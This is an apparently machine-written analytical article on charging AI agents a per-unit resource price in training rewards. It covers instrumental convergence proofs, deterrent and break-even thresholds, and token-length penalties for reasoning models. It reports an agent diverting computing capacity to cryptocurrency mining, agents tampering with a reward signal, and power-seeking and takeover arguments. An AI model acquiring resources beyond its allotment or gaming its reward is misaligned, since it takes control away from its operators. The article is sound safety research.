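# Resource prices in AI training: deterring acquisition without suppressing resource-intensive work

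## What a resource price in an AI's reward is, and what it is meant to prevent

A resource price, or cost coefficient, is a fixed amount that developers subtract from an AI system's reward during training for each unit of a resource the system takes. The unit may be an hour of computing, a dollar, a call to an outside tool, or a token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes). Developers mostly use these prices to make their systems cheaper to run. A price could also improve safety by removing the net gain in reward from acquisition, which means gaining control of resources beyond those an agent's operators gave it for the task. But the same price also penalizes legitimate work that needs many units.

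### Reward, policy and price

Resource prices are used in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The learner, called an agent, repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy sets the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much total reward as possible over the long run, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The model itself is the policy, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, so a developer who changes the reward gets a different model.

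Write *V* for the value of what the agent achieves on its task, *n* for the number of units it takes, and *λ* for the resource price. The charged reward is then

*R* = *V* − *λn*

If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each tool call subtracts 0.02, then after five calls the reward is 0.9 for a correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. *Translate-R1* (2026) trained a model to decide when a translation tool was worth calling. One of the penalties it compared took this form, subtracting a fixed *λ* from the reward for every call, whatever the outcome.

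The formula covers only metered resources, meaning those whose units the training process counts and charges for, and it applies only during training. After deployment, there is no reward to subtract from, so any restraint the model still shows is a disposition that the earlier charges produced.

### Why an uncharged agent takes resources

When *λ* is zero, the reward doesn't penalise extra units, so training favours taking them even if they are only slightly useful. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trained models to carry out tasks through several tool calls in a row, describes a small example. One component of its reward measured how many steps of a reference solution the model's calls had matched. Each additional call raised the chance of another match and carried no penalty, so this component encouraged excessive calls. The developers added an efficiency penalty to counter this.

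The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument, in 2008 and 2012, about capable agents with almost any goal. Many different agents are likely to pursue money, energy, computing power and their own continued operation, because these are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent's instrumental gain is the extra expected reward it gets from holding more resources.

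These arguments were informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put a mathematical model under them. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the actions open to it there depend on the resources it allocates to that region. Actions may consume resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is a sum over the final states of the regions:

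*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent takes the feasible strategy with the highest *U*. In this model, extra resources never reduce its options, because it can leave any surplus idle. The surplus has positive value if the best available plan includes an action that requires it. The agent will therefore take an action that enlarges its pool unless its utility function includes a specific reason not to.

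An agent may interfere with a region to which it is indifferent, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show why, using what they call a "cheap lunch": a course of action within the region that uses some resources along the way, recovers them, and yields new ones. Their example is the production of solar panels. Making the panels takes a good deal of energy, but they later collect more than was used to make them.

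They prove three theorems about cheap lunches. The first is that if the best overall plan leaves enough resources idle to carry one out, at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region the agent is indifferent to. This result is weak because another optimal strategy may leave the region alone. The second, stronger theorem is that if the region's resources make possible a plan for the *other* regions that beats anything achievable without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The third extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region's state, with utility there that can vary by at most Δ*u*. Such an agent will still take the resources whenever they increase its utility elsewhere by more than Δ*u*.

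In a toy example, the regions are strings of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions it values. It can burn a bit to get one unit of energy and use that unit to flip another bit. If the regions it values start with enough zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to.

### What a charge changes in the model

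The proofs assume that utility depends only on the final states of the regions. Utility has no term for how many resources the agent gathered along the way, so the solar panels don't reduce it.

A resource price subtracts *λ* for every unit the agent gathers from the indifferent region, so the agent maximizes *U* − *λn*, where *n* is the number of units gathered. The panels still return the energy that went into them, but this doesn't cancel the penalty, which comes out of the agent's utility rather than its stock of energy. Resources still widen the agent's choice of actions, but gathering them now incurs a penalty.

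The first theorem depends on a tie, since a plan with the cheap lunch scores exactly as well as the same plan without it. Any positive price breaks the tie in favour of leaving the resources where they are. The second theorem still holds in a weaker form. If the resources make a better plan possible, the agent still takes them when the improvement is larger than *λn*. The price plays the same role as Δ*u* in the third theorem, except that it grows with the quantity taken. A tiny price is enough to stop pointless accumulation, but when acquisition brings a real instrumental gain, the price must be high enough to outweigh that gain.

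The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked on the model, describes the original result in similar terms in its summary, *New paper*. It says that agents extract resources from regions they are indifferent to if the resources' usefulness outweighs the cost of extraction. A resource price is an artificial extraction cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares saw two ways to avoid the danger, which were to build agents that do not maximize, or to choose a goal that gives an agent the right incentives towards the regions people live in. A price belongs with the second, but it is much cruder than what they had in mind, because it only raises the cost of taking resources from those regions and contains no information about what people value there.

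### How far the convergence claim reaches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is idealized. It finds the best strategy, which in a realistic environment would require something close to omniscience, and they say their model is not suited to determining when a limited agent would start to behave this way. A language model trained with reinforcement learning is even further from the ideal. Past rewards shaped its policy, but whether it weighs gains against charges as the formula implies has to be tested experimentally.

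Philosophers have questioned the convergence claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position extends that range in every direction compared with another, an agent with almost any goals will prefer it, and will even give something up or take some risk to reach it. Having more money, energy or compute may come close to this, though Tarsney warns that the comparison is heavily idealized. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for these choices, no ranking of all possible positions by power can be used to predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An agent that is content with most outcomes will want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to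 please will want better odds of the few good ones, and there may be no way to say which position gives more power overall.

Tarsney quotes another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who observes that cost-free abilities can, by definition, never be a disadvantage. A resource price attaches a cost to the ability. An agent that takes the units can no longer get the same result without the charge, so its choice becomes one of the mixed kind, where the general argument no longer settles what it will do. Tarsney allows an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. They would mostly find it tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or the costs of seeking it were very high. A charge that deters an agent from taking a few spare processors may be too small to deter it from seeking that much power.

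Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him with many goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In his view, the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to show that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This is a serious objection to the catastrophic version of the thesis, but the case for a resource price requires only that some agents will sometimes take more than they should because they benefit from the excess. Thorstad's argument does suggest that a price is one deterrent among several, and that an agent with suitable scruples might need none.

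The evidence from actual training is mixed. Alparslan (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think on a benchmark for behaviour such as resource acquisition, deception and resistance to oversight. The model showed such behaviour in 25.0% of cases before reinforcement learning, 46.1% around the 200th step and 11.8% by the end. Preliminary results for a larger model in the same family also showed a decline, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but did not include intermediate versions. These figures cover one model family and one benchmark, and the automated judges agreed with one another only moderately, so the absolute rates may be unreliable. They are still evidence against the view that resource-seeking simply increases with more reinforcement learning.

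Unwanted resource acquisition has occurred in practice. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in *Let It Flow* (2025) that its agent ROME diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning, although no task requested or required it.

### From saving money to deterring acquisition

Developers already commonly penalize token use and tool calls in training, usually to make answers cheaper and faster. Using the same deduction from reward to keep an agent from acquiring resources is a further proposal, and success at reducing token use and tool calls is weak evidence that it would work.

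A price meant to encourage efficiency applies to resources the developers gave the agent and can easily count, whereas a price meant to deter acquisition has to cover resources they did not give it, which may go uncounted. An agent charged for each tool call, for example, may need only one call to take over a rack of processors. Setting the price slightly too low also matters more when the aim is to deter acquisition. With an efficiency price, the result is a few wasteful calls, but with a deterrent price, acquisition still increases the agent's net reward, so training will continue to reinforce it.

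A price set high for safety also penalizes legitimate work that needs a lot of resources. Developers concerned only with efficiency have met the same problem. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to use fewer tool calls, rejects the raw number of calls as a measure of cost because tasks differ widely in how many they need.

Suppose an agent with access to a computing cluster has two tasks. The first is to find an error in a small spreadsheet. One hour of computing is enough, but the agent could seize another hundred hours to keep rechecking its answer and be slightly surer of its reward. The second is to simulate the airflow over an aircraft wing, which takes at least five thousand hours. If the price per hour is high enough to make the extra hundred hours on the spreadsheet reduce the agent's net reward, the total charge for the simulation may well exceed the reward for completing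 it. In that case, training would teach the agent to abandon the simulation as well as to leave the spare machines alone.

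## The lowest price that deters acquisition and the highest price that useful work can bear

Two prices determine whether a developer can stop the spreadsheet agent from seizing spare machines and still get the wing simulation done. The deterrent price is the lowest price per unit at which no acquisition open to the agent is worthwhile. The break-even price of a useful task is the highest price per unit at which that task is still worthwhile. The derivations below are original unless a source is cited.

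### The two thresholds

Suppose an agent can take *a* units beyond its allotment, and write *g*(*a*) for its instrumental gain from them. A resource price *λ* subtracts *λa*, so the acquisition changes the agent's reward by *g*(*a*) − *λa*. Training reinforces the acquisition if this is positive and discourages it if it is negative, which happens when

*λ* > *g*(*a*)/*a*

An agent can usually choose between acquisitions of several sizes, and a price that makes one unprofitable may leave another worthwhile. The deterrent price must therefore be slightly higher than the largest value of *g*(*a*)/*a* among the available acquisitions, because the agent is indifferent when the two are equal.

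The gain counts only what the extra units add to the resources the agent already has. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point about energy when they argue that plentiful sunlight in the asteroid belt would not by itself lead an agent to leave the Earth's biosphere alone. The gain also includes any reward the units bring later, which matters if the agent pays once for machines that it keeps. The gain can be zero, since whether extra resources are useful to a system depends on the system and its constraints, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*.

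The break-even price comes from the same arithmetic. A task worth *v* that needs *n* units brings the agent *v* − *λn*, which is positive when

*λ* < *v*/*n*

A price does both jobs if it lies above the deterrent price and below the break-even price of every task that should be done. These prices make up the workable range:

largest *g*(*a*)/*a* < *λ* < smallest *v*/*n*

A single important task with a low value per unit is enough to leave no price that both deters acquisition and allows all the useful work. Multiplying every reward by the same factor, such as ten, doesn't help because both thresholds rise by that factor too.

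### Value per unit, not legitimacy

Neither formula accounts for whether the agent has permission to use the units. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) compares pairs of alternatives under a hypothetical price per unit. If two alternatives have equal payoffs and use equal amounts of the resource, their net performance is equal at every price. If one has a higher payoff for the same amount, its net performance is higher at every price. If the one with the higher payoff also uses more, the price determines which has the higher net performance. For an agent's plans, this means that an authorised job worth 32 that uses 40 units has the same net reward at any price as a theft of 40 units that gains 32.

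Suppose an agent has three plans. Fixing a bug is worth 10 and needs 2 units of a resource. Running a simulation is worth 60 and needs 100 units. Seizing 40 spare units is worth 32. The bug fix breaks even at a price of 5 per unit and the simulation at 0.6, while deterring the seizure takes a price above 32/40, or 0.8. Any price high enough to deter the seizure would therefore also deter the simulation.

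If the simulation is worth 120 instead, its break-even price rises to 1.2, and any price between 0.8 and 1.2 works. The table gives the net reward from each plan at four prices.

| Price per unit | Bug fix | Simulation worth 60 | Simulation worth 120 | Seizing 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 70 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 8.6 | −10 | 50 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | −30 | 30 | −4 |
| 1.3 | 7.4 | −70 | −10 | −20 |

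With the cheaper simulation, prices between 0.6 and 0.8 are worse than no price at all. At 0.7, training teaches the agent to drop the simulation but still rewards the seizure. A developer who raises a failed price a little at a time could pass through this range and lose useful work before deterring the seizure.

It may look as though the developer could simply double the reward for the simulation. That works if the gain from the seizure comes from some other task. It fails if the agent wants the extra units to improve its odds on the simulation itself, because the gain then doubles too. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability *p* using its allotted *n* units, and *a* further units raise that probability by Δ*p*. The deterrent price is *v*Δ*p*/*a* and the break-even price is *pv*/*n*. The value *v* cancels, and a workable range exists only if

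Δ*p*/*a* < *p*/*n*

A price can deter the acquisition of extra units without discouraging use of the allotted ones only if the extra units add less probability of success per unit. Suppose 100 allotted units give a 60% chance of success and 40 more would raise it to 90%. Each extra unit then adds an average of 0.0075, compared with 0.006 for each allotted unit, so any price high enough to deter acquisition would also make the allotted units not worth using, however large the reward.

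### A guarantee against every acquisition above a given size

If the reward has a ceiling, developers can choose a price that is certain to deter large acquisitions even when they have no idea how much an agent would gain from extra resources. A reward has a ceiling when, for example, a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reward before charges always lies between 0 and *V*ₘₐₓ, and the developer wants to deter every acquisition of *a*₀ or more units. The price that guarantees this is

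*λ* = *V*ₘₐₓ/*a*₀

An acquisition can raise the agent's reward by at most *V*ₘₐₓ, because the reward can't exceed that ceiling. At this price, taking *a*₀ or more units incurs a charge of at least *V*ₘₐₓ, so the agent can't profit, whatever it does with the units. (A slightly higher price removes the possibility of a tie.) Any lower price would let the agent profit from acquiring exactly *a*₀ units if they raised its reward from 0 to *V*ₘₐₓ.

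The price that deters every large acquisition also stops every large useful task, because no task is worth more than *V*ₘₐₓ and any task that needs *a*₀ or more units incurs a charge at least that large. Guaranteeing deterrence through price therefore has the same effect as capping the number of units a task can use.

In the three-plan example, suppose the ceiling is 120 and the developer wants to rule out all seizures of 40 units or more without estimating their gain. The price is then 120/40, or 3 per unit. At that price the bug fix still has a net reward of 4, but the simulation worth 120 has a net loss of 180. The simulation would have netted 30 at a price of 0.9, but the developer could set that price only by knowing that the seizure gains 32.

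A price set this way is stricter than a cap. At a price of 3 per unit, a task worth 100 that needs 39 units would be charged 117, for a net loss of 17, while a cap of 39 units would allow it at full reward. However, the price also discourages waste below the limit, which a cap doesn't do.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested a charge close to this bound. They trained agents on tasks worth 0 or 1 and told each agent its budget. One of the reward formulas they compared subtracts half the ratio of spending to budget. For a budget of *B* units, the price is 1/(2*B*) per unit and the size limit is 2*B*. An agent that uses twice its budget to solve its task gets a reward of 0, about the same as one that gives up immediately.

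The formula also caps the total charge at 1, so an agent that has used twice its budget can take any amount more at no further charge. To deter acquisition, a developer would have to let the charge keep growing with use.

If the aim is a size limit, a developer could impose one directly instead of using a price. Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget in deployment still requires a cut-off. During training, however, cutting the agent off at its budget worked less well than letting it overspend and then giving it no reward. Across their experiments, the share of tasks solved within budget by agents trained with the cut-off was on average 7.56 percentage points below that of the best method, compared with 3.33 points for the zero-reward rule and 3.75 for the linear charge. One likely reason is that an agent that overspends and gets no reward still learns from the attempt, whereas a cut-off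 removes the overspending from the training data.

### A deterrent price computed and then tested

The actual gain can be far below the ceiling, in which case a much lower price is enough to deter acquisition. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, although the behaviour was tampering with a reward signal rather than acquiring resources. Small agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also received reward for relieving three artificial needs that built up over time. Metoyer gave them an extra action that reset all three needs to zero but had no use in the task, and then charged a price for each use.

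The needs could yield at most 0.75 in an episode. On a simplified version of the grid, Metoyer computed the best policy exactly and found that the reset action was worth only 0.012 to that policy. At prices above 0.0114 per press, the best policy no longer used the reset action.

Metoyer then trained 20 agents at each of four prices. With no charge, 1 of the 20 learned to solve the task. At 0.01, just below the computed threshold, 3 did. At 0.1 and at 1, all 20 did. These results match what the threshold predicts, but Metoyer tried no price between 0.01 and 0.1. The calculation also left out one of the three needs, so the true threshold may be higher. At 0.1, almost nine times the computed threshold, 7 of the 20 agents still averaged at least one press per episode.

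The formula also leaves out one cause of the failures at low prices. The best policy solves the task at every price, including zero, because pressing once or twice barely delays it. But the trained agents kept pressing throughout long episodes and mostly never learned to open the door. The price removed the profit from pressing and also seems to have removed an obstacle to learning. Metoyer had wrongly predicted that a price of 0.1 would be too low to restore performance on the task.

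Setting the price was easy in this case because the reset action had no legitimate use, so there was no break-even price to stay below. The agents learned faster at a price of 1 than at 0.1, and a developer can charge a lot for such an action. This doesn't work for computing time, because the simulation needs the same units as the seizure.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

So far the agent could seize either 0 or 40 units. Suppose instead that it can take any amount up to 40, and that the first units are the most useful. It gains 20 from the first 10 units, 8 from the next 10 and 4 from the last 20. The total gain is still 32, but the ratio *g*(*a*)/*a* is 2 for the first 10 units, 1.4 for the first 20 and 0.8 for all 40.

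The deterrent price is therefore at least 2, well above the 1.2 that even the more valuable simulation can bear. When returns diminish, the deterrent price depends on the value of the first units, which is higher than the average over a large seizure. In Metoyer's results, for example, when the needs grew faster, the best policy pressed twice and gained 0.048 in total, or 0.024 per press. The price that stopped it from pressing altogether was 0.035, which suggests that one press was worth more than the other.

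A lower price still reduces the quantity taken. At 0.9, the agent in the example takes the first 10 units for a net gain of 11 and leaves the other 30, because the charge for each remaining batch exceeds its gain. A developer who can tolerate a seizure of 10 units but not 40 therefore has a workable price. It only needs to exceed the gain from the next batch divided by its size, which in this example is 8/10, or 0.8.

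*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) shows how steep this decline can be. It describes a control system called MINT, which doses through two channels under a hard limit on activations. In one test, the researchers replaced the limit with a penalty of 0.1 in the reward. The agent then used 42.6 more activations per episode, for a total of 82.6, and kept the controlled quantity in the target range 96.67% of the time, up from 91.04%. Each additional percentage point took an average of 7.57 activations, 17 times MINT's average per point.

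In principle, such a wide gap between what the last units add and what the average unit adds leaves plenty of room to set a price. But the penalty in this test was too low to discourage the extra activations. According to the paper, no penalty chosen without seeing the test cases would have guaranteed that the limit was met. The comparison is confounded because the researchers also removed the agent's information about its remaining budget.

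Diminishing returns affect useful tasks as well. Suppose the simulation worth 120 has a rougher version that needs 30 units and is worth 90. The full version adds 30 in value for 70 more units, or about 0.43 per unit. At any price above that, the agent runs the rough version, even though the full one would be worth running at prices up to 1.2 if it were the only option. If the developer needs the full version, the price has to stay below 0.43, but deterring the seizure takes a price above 0.8, so no price does both. Running the rough version is harder to notice than a refusal because the agent still returns a result.

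When acquisition has increasing returns, large seizures gain more per unit than small ones. If seizing 40 units gains 32 and seizing 400 gains 800, the gain per unit rises from 0.8 to 2. A price of 0.9 per unit deters the small seizure, but the large one still has a net gain of 440. A developer who tested this price only on small seizures would wrongly conclude that it deters acquisition.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) analyses an AI in a similar position. The AI invests resources in the power to take resources from people, and it must take from weaker people before stronger ones. Under the paper's conditions, the marginal benefit of more power always exceeds its cost, so the AI never stops at an intermediate level. A resource price would add to that cost, but to deter the AI it would have to outweigh the benefit of acquiring as much power as possible. If the reward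 has a ceiling, returns can't increase forever, and the ratio of reward to resources peaks at some finite size. That size may still be far larger than anything the developer has tested.

### All-or-nothing tasks

Many tasks are worth nothing until they are complete. Half a simulation may have no value, so the agent can't respond to a higher price by doing slightly less. Raising the price from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the net reward for the simulation worth 60 from 1 to -1, which removes the agent's incentive to run it at all.

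Operations researchers met this difficulty when they used prices to divide limited resources among competing activities. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that any solution the method finds is optimal, whatever the shape of the payoffs. The method doesn't always find a solution. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restated the central theorem that the best plan under a price is also the best of all plans that use no more of the resource than it does. If another plan achieved more without using more of the resource, it would have a higher reward after the charge for the resource, so the agent would have chosen it.

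Every price leads to a plan that some cap would also have produced, but some caps lead to plans that no price would produce. Brooks and Geoffrion say that no suitable price exists for many practical problems.

The three-plan example, with the simulation worth 60, is one of these. Suppose the agent can carry out any combination of the plans. The developer wants only the bug fix and the simulation, which together use 102 units and are worth 70. Below a price of 0.6, the agent carries out all three plans. Between 0.6 and 0.8, it fixes the bug and seizes the units. Between 0.8 and 5, it only fixes the bug. No price produces the combination the developer wants, but a cap of 102 units does, because no other combination within that limit is worth as much.

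*Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives a general test, using a curve of the best achievable value against the number of units used. A price can produce the plan at a given point only if a straight line with that price as its slope touches the curve there without cutting through it. No price can produce the wanted combination, which uses 102 units and is worth 70, because it lies below the line between two other points on the curve. The bug fix and seizure together use 42 units and are worth 42, while all three plans use 142 units and are worth 102. The line between those points passes through 78 at 102 units. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* proves the corresponding result for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, where prices can produce the best solution only if it is a corner of the set of possibilities.

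The cap works here partly by luck. On a day when nobody needs the simulation, 102 units are more than enough for the seizure, and the agent will carry it out. The developer has to match the cap to the work at hand, which requires knowing how much that work needs.

### Uncertain success

An agent usually pays for its units whether or not it succeeds. If it completes a task with probability *p*, the task is worth *pv* on average and the break-even price falls to *pv*/*n*. With a 50% chance of success, the simulation worth 120 has a break-even price of 0.6, so no price can both deter acquisition and leave the simulation worth running. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) applies the same principle to AI coding, where more computation is worthwhile only if the expected gain in solved problems justifies its cost.

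The range can reopen if the agent learns to recognise failure early. Suppose it can tell after 20 units that a run will fail, and stops. It then uses 100 units half the time and 20 units the other half, an average of 60. The expected value is also 60, so the break-even price rises to 1.0, above the 0.8 needed for deterrence. Training an agent to stop failing runs early may therefore do as much to make a price workable as raising its success rate.

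Success rates also change during training. If the model completes the simulation in only a tenth of its attempts at first, the break-even price starts at 0.12. A developer who charges 0.9 from the first step could teach the model to avoid the task before it learns how to do it. Raising the price as the solve rate improves would prevent this, but acquisition would remain profitable in the meantime.

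If an attempted seizure may fail and the agent is charged only for the units it gets, the expected gain and the expected charge shrink in proportion, so the deterrent price stays at *g*(*a*)/*a*. If the seizure succeeds but the meter misses some of the units, only the charge shrinks, and the deterrent price rises. When the meter records half of the units, the developer has to charge more than 1.6 to deter a seizure that a price of 0.8 would have stopped with full metering. The developer also charges this higher price for every unit the simulation uses, because it supplied those units and can count them.

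### Errors in the estimate of the gain

The deterrent price depends on an estimate of *g*, and in this example an underestimate of about 6% removes the whole deterrent. If the developer estimates the gain from the seizure at 30 when it is actually 32, and charges 0.76 per unit, the agent pays 30.4 to take all 40 units and nets 1.6. An overestimate does no harm until the price exceeds the break-even price of some useful task.

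The same problem arises in setting legal damages. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) compare making wrongdoers pay for what they gained with making them pay for the harm they caused. If someone gains $1,000 from an act and the court charges them an estimated gain of $950, they still profit by $50 and will commit the act whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A payment based on harm is much less sensitive to such errors, because when the harm greatly exceeds the gain, even a badly mistaken estimate of the harm will probably still be more than $1,000.

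They illustrate the difference with a population of a million people, whose possible gains and harms are spread evenly between $1 and $100. People pay only if the court judges that the harm exceeded the gain, and they know in advance what errors the court will make. With errors of up to $1 in both estimates, gain-based payments reduce total welfare by 32% from its maximum, and harm-based payments by less than 1%. If the error in estimating harm can reach $25, the losses are 35% and 4%. The assumption that people know the errors fits reinforcement learning fairly well, because an agent that tries an acquisition during training receives the actual net reward and so learns whether the developer has set the price too low.

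A deterrent price, like other gain-based payments, can fail if the developer underestimates the gain, so it needs a margin. If the estimate of *g* could be too low by a factor of *k*, the price has to be *k* times the estimated ratio and still below every break-even price. In the example with the simulation worth 120, the thresholds are 0.8 and 1.2, so *k* must be less than 1.5. That is a small margin for a quantity as hard to estimate as the value of spare computing to an AI system.

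Basing the price on harm would give a larger margin, but a flat price can't copy the legal arrangement in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, where people pay for the harm of their own acts. A flat price is the same for every unit, whatever the agent does with it. If seizing 40 units does damage worth 160, the harm-based price is 4 per unit. That deters the seizure even if the developer has underestimated the gain from it several times over. But at the same price, a harmless simulation that uses 100 units and is worth 120 would cost 400.

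## What happens when reasoning models are charged for tokens

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. This working is a convenient example of resource-intensive work because developers can count every token, check answers to mathematics problems automatically, and choose problems of very different sizes. In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured a 7-billion-parameter model that imitates the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. It wrote an average of 687 tokens on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 12,228 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

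Much of the reasoning these models write out is redundant. According to Feng and colleagues, an ordinary language model solves 8*x* + 9 = 23 in about 50 tokens, while a reasoning model may use more than 1,000. Developers therefore penalize length, and their results give some idea of how high a token price can go before useful work suffers. The results don't show whether a price deters acquisition, because the models have no opportunity to take control of anything beyond their own tokens, so the price can only deter padding.

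### How a length penalty enters training

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. The training program scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

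Without a charge, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever their length. The plainest uniform penalty subtracts a fixed price for each token, just as one version of Translate-R1 did for each tool call. An answer of *L* tokens then scores

*R* = *C* − *λL*

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some developers charge only correct answers and give every wrong one 0. Others charge for relative length. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette published a widely used method of this kind in 2025. It compares the length of each answer with that of the other answers to the same problem, and takes more reward from the longer ones. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as the simplest form of length penalty.

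Under GRPO, *λ* doesn't always work like a price. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct, so their scores differ only by the charge for length. GRPO divides these differences by the scores' standard deviation, which cancels *λ*, so training favours the shorter answers just as strongly at a price of 0.000001 per token as at 0.001. The same happens in a group of wrong answers if the developer charges for those too. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) abandoned GRPO in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* because it magnified the length charge, which shortened answers very quickly and reduced accuracy.

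### The 1/*L* bound

Feng and colleagues derive an upper limit on the price, which is the break-even price of a task worth 1. If *L* is the smallest number of tokens in which the model can solve a problem, a correct answer earns at most 1 − *λL*. That beats an immediate wrong answer, which earns about 0, only if

*λ* < 1/*L*

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, solving a problem that needs 500 tokens yields a positive net reward only when the price is below 0.002 per token. For a problem that needs 12,000 tokens, the price must be below about 0.000083. At a price of 0.001, the short solution has a net reward of 0.5 and the long one has a net reward of -11. At 0.00008, the long solution has a net reward of 0.04, but the price barely discourages padding, because doubling the short solution to 1,000 tokens only reduces its net reward from 0.96 to 0.92.

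Feng and colleagues conclude that a uniform price must either make the model give up on hard problems or fail to discourage padding on easy ones. The second half of this argument is weaker under GRPO, the method they use, because on an easy problem many groups consist entirely of correct answers, and in those groups even a tiny price favours shorter answers.

If the developer also charges for wrong answers, the limit falls to *p*/*L*, where *p* is the model's chance of success, as it does for any task that may fail. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 91.5% of GSM8K problems, and 38.6% of the 2025 AIME problems with an average of 12,977 tokens. If we use the average lengths as the lengths required, the limit is about 0.0013 per token for GSM8K and 0.00003 for AIME. The AIME problems take 19 times as many tokens, but their limit is lower by a factor of 45 because the model also solves a smaller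 share of them.

### Why the bound doesn't apply to normalized length

The penalty in PACE's own experiments is not based on raw length. It uses

*P* = (*L* − *L*ₘᵢₙ)/(*L*ₘₐₓ − *L*ₘᵢₙ)

where *L*ₘᵢₙ and *L*ₘₐₓ are the shortest and longest lengths among the sampled answers to the same problem. *P* is therefore always between 0 and 1. The training program multiplies it by a coefficient *α* and subtracts the result from the score, so a correct answer earns at least 1 − *α* even if it is 12,000 tokens long. As long as *α* is below 1, every correct answer is profitable, and the 1/*L* bound doesn't apply.

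Normalizing length already produces a crude task-dependent price, equal to *α*/(*L*ₘₐₓ − *L*ₘᵢₙ) per token. If *α* is 0.5 and the answers to an easy problem run from 400 to 900 tokens, each extra token lowers the reward by 0.001. For a hard problem with answers of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, each extra token lowers it by about 0.00006.

A different limit replaces 1/*L* because the formula also penalizes wrong answers. An attempt of the maximum length earns *p* − *α* on average, while giving up at the minimum length earns 0. Long attempts are therefore worthwhile only if *α* is below the model's chance of success. With *α* at 0.5, a model that solves a problem once in five tries would earn more by giving up. A uniform normalized penalty can thus still discourage work on hard problems because the model often fails at them, regardless of their length.

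### PACE's experiment

Feng and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on a public collection of reinforcement learning problems called Skywork. To see the effect of a uniform penalty, they tracked accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, which they grouped by how often the model solved each one in 32 attempts. As training went on, accuracy stayed high on problems with a solve rate above 75% and fell sharply on the rest. In one example, the penalty shortened the model's reasoning from 258 tokens to 28, and the model skipped essential steps and got the answer wrong.

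The main comparison covers GSM8K, MATH500 and two years of AIME problems. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Arora and Zanette's uniform method, called Efficient-R in the comparison, cut tokens by 39.7% and reduced average accuracy from 68.9% to 65.2%. PACE, which lowers the penalty on problems the model often fails, cut tokens by 55.7% and raised average accuracy to 69.5%.

Efficient-R's losses did not follow difficulty as the 1/*L* bound would suggest. It lost 4.3 points on both MATH500 and GSM8K, where solutions are shortest. It lost 5.3 points on the 2025 AIME but only 0.8 on the 2024 AIME. A penalty on relative length applies to short solutions as well as long ones, and Efficient-R removed 61.7% of the tokens on GSM8K compared with 39.0% on the 2024 AIME.

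PACE changes the opening of each answer as well as the token penalty. For the first 100 training steps, it starts each answer with the opening of a short solution that the original model wrote earlier. The supplied opening shrinks from 512 tokens to zero. Feng and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out each component in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent.

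| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7 | 38.6 | 92.8 |
| Full PACE | 52.7 | 39.4 | 93.1 |
| Without the difficulty-based price | 42.5 | 31.6 | 80.2 |
| Without the supplied openings | 45.6 | 32.5 | 90.2 |

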